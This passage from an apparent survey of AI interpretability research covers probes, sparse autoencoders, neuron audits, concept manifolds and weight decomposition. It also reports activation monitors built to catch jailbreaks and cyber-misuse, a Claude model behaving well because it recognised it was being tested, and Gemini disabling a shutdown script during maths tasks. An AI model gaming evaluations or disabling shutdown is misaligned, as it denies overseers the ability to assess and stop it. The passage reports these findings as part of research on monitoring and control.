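over all the tokens. The weights have to compete, which causes trouble in long texts. If one revealing token has q · h = 5 and every other token has 0, it gets 60 per cent of the total weight among 100 tokens but only 1.5 per cent among 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, and does this for several score vectors before adding the results. They wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, because training on long ones cost over ten times as much.

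Attention probes aren't strictly linear, since the activations determine the weights as well as the scores. But researchers use them the same way as linear probes, by starting with a question, labelling examples and reading the answer from the whole vector.

### Probes on deployed models

Linear probes are practical for AI companies because a language model computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds very little computation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Probes were also competitive with language models the researchers had fine-tuned as classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) about chemical, biological, radiological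 and nuclear dangers.

Google DeepMind has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues, whose experiments informed that deployment, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as having Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two methods, relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to the language model. Sending 8 per cent of cases to the language model brought the error rate below that of either method alone, although the error bars were wide. The new probe designs did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

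Reflection AI built a more elaborate monitor for its Beam model, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The monitor has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so it is not a linear probe either. It scores every token as the model works, which should let the company intervene partway through a response. To train it, the researchers used a language model to divide conversations into more than a million chunks and label each one separately, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it get different labels.

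With the threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations, the monitor caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks in the test set. A language model reading the text caught 72.7 per cent. Running the monitor on one additional graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent.

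These figures are impressive, but they probably overstate how well the monitor works. The labelling procedure left any chunk unlabelled if the judge couldn't settle on an answer, so the accuracy score excludes the hardest cases. Attackers also can't change tactics in response to the probe in a replay.

### Choosing tools by results

Some of the most active advocates of probes hold the more general view that researchers should use whatever measurably works. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team set out this view on 1 December 2025 in a post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team recommends choosing a "proxy task", a test with a clear result that stands in for some larger safety goal, and trying the simplest methods on it first.

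Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored zero for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it could often tell that they were tests. When researchers found a direction associated with recognising an evaluation and subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple steering, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. The DeepMind team had also expected probes built on SAE latents to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

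The team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering and has made SAE research a lower priority. It still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody has thought to look for, and it wants others to continue reverse engineering as "one bet among many". For a concept that researchers can already name, it recommends building a dataset, which is the closest the post comes to making the case for probes. The post lists probing as a simple method, alongside prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Another of its examples needed no probe. Gemini sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through mathematics problems. The researchers read its reasoning, suspected that the instructions had confused it, and clarified the prompt, after which Gemini complied every time.

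Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how models think. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

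As Lindsey argues, this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly, but a monitor could use probes, SAE latents or individual neurons.

### The reply from those who still want full understanding

Critics of the pragmatic view doubt that a field can reach understanding through measurement. One reader of Nanda, Engels and colleagues objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have supplied one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the field's incentives. Interpretability research has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, but people judge it against those methods on the same metrics, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* accepts more of the framework but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer measured progress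 toward the real goal.

The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they think it already attracts more than its share of researchers. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding, since any explanation of a model should lead to predictions that could fail. They acknowledge that proxies can go wrong. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would pass a test full of them but miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for such failures, which is sensible but provides no criterion for when to stop.

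The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, disagrees more fundamentally with this way of working. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an attempt to use a model's weights and a description of its inputs to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically, without needing any examples of the catastrophe. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also covers internal components, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples is no reason to assume they are correlated in general.

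A probe breaks this rule by design. It relies on a correlation found in some samples, and its held-out score shows only that the correlation persists in similar ones. Kramár and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when probes they had trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A model that behaved well until some rare condition arose would be a much harder case, because researchers might have no positive examples to label. But ARC's alternative is a long way from replacing probes. One of the best results Winer reports is a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights, and ARC still has to work out how to handle the inputs that real language models receive.

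### What a probe leaves open

Labels are easier to get now that language models can produce them by the million, but a probe trained on them also learns the labeller's mistakes and definition of harm. It detects only what the labels mark. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* needed two probes for every fine-tuned model, one for harmful behaviour and one for the model's own assessment of whether it was misaligned. Neither was designed to reveal any other difference between the models.

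It can be unclear which property a linear probe detects. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) fits difference-of-means probes to examples of likely and unlikely tokens in non-factual text, then tests them on true and false statements. The training labels mark plausibility rather than truth, so to the extent that these probes classify the statements correctly, a high score on a truth dataset can't establish that a probe detects truth.

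A good score also does not show that the network uses the information. In the two-dimensional example, the probe would classify all four texts correctly even if every later layer ignored both numbers. A researcher who wants to explain the model's answer therefore has to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes.

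## The case for the network's own neurons

Probes depend on someone's labels and SAEs on someone's training objective, but neurons are already part of the network's computation. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes what researchers lose when they stop reading neurons directly, though it takes no side on which unit is better. With neurons, researchers don't have to train a second model and worry about its mistakes. They can switch off a neuron they have described to see what it does, and they can take the same reading from another checkpoint and compare the two.

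### Why researchers gave up on neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. Much of what they found in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, looked promising. They could follow how the network built a circle detector from curve detectors, or a car detector from wheel and window detectors. The paper *Curve Detectors* reported that the same network's curve neurons had no meaningful second function. Edges and angles activated them weakly, but this seemed a natural extension of detecting curves.

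Other neurons were harder to interpret. The most famous, number 55 in a layer called 4e, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier study, from 2013, in which Szegedy and colleagues found that individual neurons in vision models were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. This is stronger evidence against using neurons than a few odd examples, because it suggests that the neurons' axes have no special meaning.

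Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 study when neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 were active, describe each neuron in words, and check whether the description predicted its activations. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Either the other neurons had no short description, or GPT-4 couldn't find it by summarising examples. Many researchers concluded that the problem lay in the neurons and turned to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap say researchers also moved to SAEs because networks seemed to change how they represented a concept from one layer to the next, and because no single neuron seemed to hold a fact.

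Automated descriptions have improved since then, partly because researchers stopped requiring one description per neuron. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one language-model agent proposes an explanation from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, and another splits it into single conditions. A clustering step groups similar conditions, and a last agent revises each group's description, checking it against real activations. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about five groups on average, and neurons in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B had between two and three. The final descriptions correlated with the activations at 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer, and the revisions accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained, so these descriptions are informative but still miss much of the neurons' behavior.

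A description of when a neuron is active can also miss what the neuron does. For example, the automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, of a kind researchers introduced in 2024, did not mention John.

### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Cammarata worked on both *Zoom In* and the OpenAI project, and now argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the evidence.

The early researchers relied on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a synthetic image to raise a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training set contains many cats and dogs, and according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the algorithm tended to add fur and whiskers that had little to do with the neuron. Cammarata made the synthetic images activate the network along the same paths as real photographs, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation.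 The cat-and-car neuron then appeared to detect a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, flames and jets of water activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

This description is better than "cats and cars" because it covers images that the old one leaves out. A sufficiently abstract phrase can cover almost any pair of objects, so the images that suppress the neuron matter most, because they show what this description excludes. But the neuron still can't distinguish a cat from a car, so anyone who wants to know how the network recognises cats has to study it along with other neurons.

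Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car neuron appeared to pass its signal to a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing information about the car across these neurons, alongside their other jobs, for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and they feed into the recognition of both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition.

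Neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 are hard to interpret, and the same is true when Cammarata retrains the original design. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. With the same data and a similar model size, but a modern design with residual connections, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. If this is right, many polysemantic neurons result from a design that learns badly rather than from a shortage of neurons, and neurons may be a poor unit for interpreting networks with such designs.

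To see what a network does when it is short of neurons, Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that the neurons became broader rather than turning into random mixtures. They responded to any continuous curve or closed loop, whereas the original neurons had each responded to curves at one angle. This is good evidence that a layer with too few neurons can merge related features. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because most photographs contain curves and the toy models predicted superposition only for features that are rarely present. A layer that had to represent a thousand rare objects would be a better test.

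SAEs have also had some success on this network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to find curve detectors missing among the single neurons and to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But according to 雷峰网, Cammarata found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Researchers still disagree about this network, even though they have studied it longer than any other image model.

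### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first detects one thing, then also related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things.

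Recursive generalization and superposition differ on which concepts should end up sharing a neuron. In superposition, the choice is close to arbitrary as long as the concepts rarely interfere with each other, so a researcher who knows one of them can infer almost nothing about the rest. In recursive generalization, each concept is related to an earlier one, and they should appear in that order during training. A researcher who knows that a neuron detects "diy" then has a good idea of which other concepts to look for.

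Researchers can check the order by examining copies of a model saved at different points in training, and Cammarata reports finding the pattern in every case examined. Whether the concepts are related is harder to judge, because enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts, and language models are very good at generating them. A convincing test would randomly mix concepts from different neurons and measure how often a judge found an equally plausible chain between them.

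Polysemantic neurons alone can't settle the matter since, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, they don't by themselves imply superposition.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata also reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

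These are percentages of poles, and each neuron has two. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons, though the two jobs might differ. The 90 per cent figure is also not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7 per cent because, as DeepTech points out, the two studies used different models, tools and criteria. The older figure depended on how well a description predicted activations, while the newer one depends on a judgement about what counts as a single job.

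Cammarata says that this judgement changes the result. An auditor might count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or as two. How the auditor treats weak activations matters even more. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering the threshold lengthens the list of its jobs. Suppose its highest activation is 20 and its 97th percentile is 2. An auditor who studies the top 3 per cent of activations will include everything above 2, while one who requires half the maximum will start at 10. Cammarata distrusts any single rule for all neurons and prefers to consider each neuron's range.

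The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text, so it didn't reveal the connection. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

Cammarata included the overall figure of 90 per cent because early reviewers felt lost without one, and warns against taking it too precisely. The more important claim is that when concepts share a neuron, there is usually a reason. The figure is only indirect evidence for that, since a neuron could have one main function and still combine it with unrelated minor ones.

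### What happens without the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the case for neurons more formally in November 2026. They describe three results that would have counted against it: that neurons rarely have an identifiable role of their own, that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have nothing in common, and that no description predicts when a neuron is active.

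They used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A "shared" expert also processes every token.

For each token and layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. They did not change the shared expert. The model's loss in predicting the next token rose by 2.9 per cent. A starting loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. The weak activations evidently contribute little to most predictions, which supports Cammarata's focus on the strong ones.

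But a small change in average loss can hide serious damage to one ability. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, researchers zeroed a small, specially chosen set of neurons only where their inputs were negative, and the model became much worse at grammar. Doing the same to many more of the other neurons left grammar largely intact. In a Swish neuron, a negative gate never produces a value below −0.28, so these activations are usually weak, and selecting activations by strength would discard many of them.

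### Modes and descriptions

To count a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, but the researchers could usually list their modes.

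This doesn't necessarily conflict with the two to five groups per neuron in *NeuronScope*, because the studies used different models and counted different things. Liu and colleagues grouped descriptions by meaning and counted every group, however little it affected the model. A mode depends on the neuron's connections and matters in proportion to its effects. Counting modes is more useful for tracing a computation, but a rare mode could be the important one for someone who wants to know every situation in which a neuron might act.

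The researchers also had agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, which they gave to another model. Using the description, this judge could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The comparison with random text makes the task fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to mitochondria, the description "biology" would be wrong but would still separate its passages from most random ones. The result is also less useful for finding rare events than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not the neuron fires, there would be about 53 false alarms for every correct detection.

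Cammarata's essay includes a harder version of the test. According to DeepTech, an agent used the descriptions of 200 random neurons to write texts that should activate each neuron, along with similar texts that should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of the similar texts. The descriptions therefore capture more than the general topic, although they fail fairly often.

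A description should also predict how strongly a neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the network, and replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had estimated from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could have undone. If switching the neuron off does 10 units of damage and a simulation could undo at most 8, a score of 73 per cent means 5.8 units, or 58 per cent of the total. This test is stricter than detection because the estimates have to be accurate where the neuron affects the output.

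Finally, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that drives the neuron. They may be incomplete, since a text can produce a very high activation by containing only one of the things the neuron responds to.

How far these results generalise depends on the texts as well as the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt.

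### Random directions as a baseline

A good score for neurons shows that neurons are special only if random directions in the same layer score worse. If random directions scored just as well, as Szegedy and colleagues' finding would suggest, the result would reflect the describing agent or the data.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each of which fires independently on 1 per cent of tokens. A direction that mixes all of them will be active on 63 per cent of tokens, because any of the 100 neurons can activate it. In that layer, neurons should score much higher than random directions on interpretability. But if the network's real features were spread across all the neurons, each neuron would be as mixed as a random direction, and the two should score about the same.

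The sparsity test also has a chance baseline. Randomly rotating a vector of 4,096 activations gives new entries that roughly follow a bell curve, whatever the original vector was. The 320 largest in magnitude (7.8 per cent) will hold about 38 per cent of the vector's squared length. If the 320 strongest neurons hold much more than that, the network's own axes are unusually sparse. The neurons could still be polysemantic, because a neuron that responds to two rare and unrelated things is also inactive most of the time.

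Tigges and colleagues use random directions as baselines in their analysis of modes, which is sensible because a clustering method will sort almost any collection of examples into groups. However, the headline figures of 2.9, 95 and 73 per cent do not compare neurons with random directions, so on their own they show that neurons are usable, but not that neurons are better than other units.

An earlier comparison, the 2023 paper *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, favoured learned features. It scored automated descriptions of neurons, random directions, principal components and sparse features. The sparse features had an advantage because each had a learned threshold that removed weak, noisy activations, but they still scored significantly higher than neurons or random directions after it was removed. Even so, the comparison shows how much the treatment of weak activations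 can matter. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on a neuron's strongest activations, which gives neurons a benefit that sparse features already had.

### Larger models use more neurons

The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including 17 dense models and six mixtures of experts. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent.

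In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
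| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons that Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent, according to inneratom-ai's calculation. The figures fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18 per cent. The study found it more efficient to rank the shared expert's neurons together with the others, which reduced the share needed to stay within the same limit to 12 per cent.

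These results refute the ideas that a few per cent of neurons are enough in language models generally and that larger models need fewer active parts. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token, even if each has a perfect description. But the increase may be partly due to the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount, and they have to preserve their predictions more exactly. Larger models also contain more knowledge, so one would expect them to use more parts.

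The study doesn't contradict Cammarata's main claim, because a model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons per token and each could still have one clear function. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent figure separately. The study counts neurons for whole predictions, which doesn't determine how many one particular behaviour needs, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. The study is also compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once, which concerns what each neuron contributes, not how many are active.

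### What the router contributes

Mixtures of experts raise a further problem, because the router sorts the tokens before they reach any expert's neurons. A neuron that responds to all numbers would look like a date neuron if its expert received only dates, even though it was mostly the router that separated dates from prices and telephone numbers.

inneratom-ai found signs of this in two models. The strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to them. When the study grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, in place of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from the sorting. The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect there could be smaller.

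Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared dense and mixture-of-experts models using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and the gap widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. This would fit with routing making neurons more selective, but it's unclear whether the neurons learn narrower functions or merely receive a narrower range of tokens. Dense and mixture-of-experts models were roughly similar in Cammarata's audits, and routing can't explain the results for Qwen3-32B because that model is dense.

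The distinction hardly matters for some purposes. The imaginary neuron never receives prices when the model runs normally, so calling it a date neuron correctly predicts what it will do. The description would fail if an unusual prompt or further training led the router to send it other inputs.

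## The case for subspaces, weights or verbal descriptions instead

SAEs, linear probes and neurons all describe a concept with a single number taken from the network's activations. Some researchers think it is a mistake to use a single number, or to take it from activations. They would rather study shapes in activation space, study the weights, or translate whole activation vectors into English. Others would train a different kind of network.

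### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday as day 0 and day k at an angle of 2πk/7. Two coordinates describe each day.

| Day | Angle | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
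| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The horizontal direction alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Tilting it slightly would give each day a different reading, but the readings would still rise for half the week and fall for the other half, so they wouldn't match the order of the days. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two adjacent days furthest apart. On the circle, moving forward one day is a rotation. The new horizontal value is 0.62 times the old one minus 0.78 times the old vertical value, so the network needs both values to calculate it.

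*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, which wraps around at the end of the week or year.

An SAE can reconstruct this circle perfectly without revealing that the days form a circle. Because latents can't be negative, reaching every point takes at least three of them, which could be spaced 120 degrees apart, but most days would then need two active at once. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, only one needs to be active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours splitting the circle into seven latents, and a list of those latents doesn't show the order of the days.

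The pieces are also awkward for steering. Adding the Tuesday latent at full strength to a Monday activation gives (1.62, 0.78). This point is only halfway around the circle to Tuesday and 80 per cent further from the centre than it should be. To move along the circle, a researcher has to lower one latent while raising the other.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this problem in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct the manifolds (curved shapes with few dimensions, such as circles or bent sheets) for concepts such as days, colours, temperatures and years. A small fixed group of latents was never enough. The SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents, each covering one region. For years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded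 to the last digit and so were active for one year in each decade.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability, and they tried to recover them from ordinary SAEs by looking at which latents are active together. Latents for different days are almost never active together, which is itself a sign that they belong to one shape. Comparing the latents' directions worked poorly, as the table suggests, because Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. The method recovered known shapes for colours and temperature and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. But many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups, and the researchers call the method a workaround.

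The alternative is to build the shape into the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues list designs that model subspaces or manifolds instead of single directions. In the weekday example, an SAE could let a pair of latents take negative values and penalise the length of the pair. Every day would then have a penalty of exactly 1, and splitting the circle among more latents would not reduce it. However, somebody has to choose the size of the groups, and a network may not use the same size for every concept.

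### Seven points or a ring

A smooth curve through seven points doesn't show that the network uses the places in between. Bhalla and colleagues had some evidence that it does, because the output probabilities changed smoothly as they steered from one day to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in the same model, and concluded that the network doesn't use them.

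Moving the activation for a weekday around the fitted circle at a constant speed changed behaviour fairly smoothly at layer 28, close to the output. At layer 2, behaviour hardly changed while the activation was near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. The smoothness may therefore come from steering so late that the network has little chance to process the result.

Then they tested whether time of day filled the gaps between days, since "late on Monday" ought to lie towards Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Sentences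 that expressed doubt between two days didn't fill the gaps either. They mostly moved the activation towards the centre, along the line for one of the days.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven latents describe the weekdays better than Bhalla and colleagues allow, although the list still leaves out their order. But weekdays suit this argument unusually well because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues left colour and other continuous concepts for later work. They also relied partly on the idea that networks are less sensitive to small changes around naturally occurring activations, which they acknowledge isn't a fully reliable sign.

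### Splitting the weights

Transcoders imitate a layer's calculation with a substitute that may work differently. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the network's own weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses this approach, and its *VPD explainer* compares the weights to a program's code.

The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

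W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs u multiplied by the result. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Δ is the remainder, so the pieces and Δ always add up to the original weights.

Any matrix can be split this way in endlessly many ways. To choose among them, VPD trains a second network to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 on each token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay. A piece with importance 0 can be switched off, fully or partly, and one with importance 0.3 can be turned down to 30 per cent. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five things:

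- the change in the model's output under the most damaging permitted combination of cuts
- the change under random permitted cuts
- the total importance of the pieces on each token
- an extra charge for pieces that are important on many tokens
- the size of Δ

The method has a strict rule that the unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a weaker test, but removing either one alone changes the result. Without the rule, the method could also create a separate piece for every training text, use only that piece when the text appeared, and reproduce the model perfectly without showing anything about how it works. With the rule, pieces created for other texts may be left on, and they would ruin the output. The earlier method in *Stochastic Parameter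 Decomposition* (2025) tried only random combinations, and researchers had used it mostly on toy models.

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 were important on each token. When the researchers made between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is probably the best result for VPD, because it suggests that the network partly determines how many units the method finds.

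The method also works on attention, which has been hard to decompose. One pair of pieces made the model attend to recent tokens. The pair was spread across several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of it.

The reconstruction is much less impressive. With only the important pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained with the same objective.

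More seriously, the strict rule holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would do the most damage. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence between the original and damaged predictions was 0.83 (zero means identical), and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Removing certain sets of "unimportant" pieces therefore wrecks the model. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

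Some pieces also did two unrelated things, depending on whether the dot product with v was positive or negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. A LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that circuits active on every token are hard to separate from one another. Nobody knows yet whether these problems get better or worse in a model a thousand times larger.

### The Jacobian lens

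A language model's last step turns a vector into words by scoring every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to an activation vector from the middle of the network. It works well near the end, but the middle layers may represent the same concept along different directions from the final layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if one slightly changed each number in an earlier one. The slopes depend on the text, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts, and over the current token and all later ones:

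J = average of (change in h_final / change in h)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W is its final matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If nudging h in some direction raises the score for "seven" with a slope of 3 in one context and 1 in another, the lens uses the average, 2. The top words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

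In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at a later layer, "seven", though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the researchers changed the model's answer by swapping the lens direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" after the model had chosen a sport. The model then named rugby.

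One experiment split the model's vector for a concept into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's still moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. A method that aims to reconstruct as much variance as possible could easily miss such a small part. But the lens leaves out nearly everything else the network represents, and because it was built to find what the model can put into words, tests of the model's answers favour it.

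The basic J-lens also has only one direction per token, which is a problem for any concept that takes several tokens to name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) makes directions for longer phrases and ranks them against the activation. It checks the ranking by keeping the candidate phrases fixed and swapping in a different activation, which should change the order.

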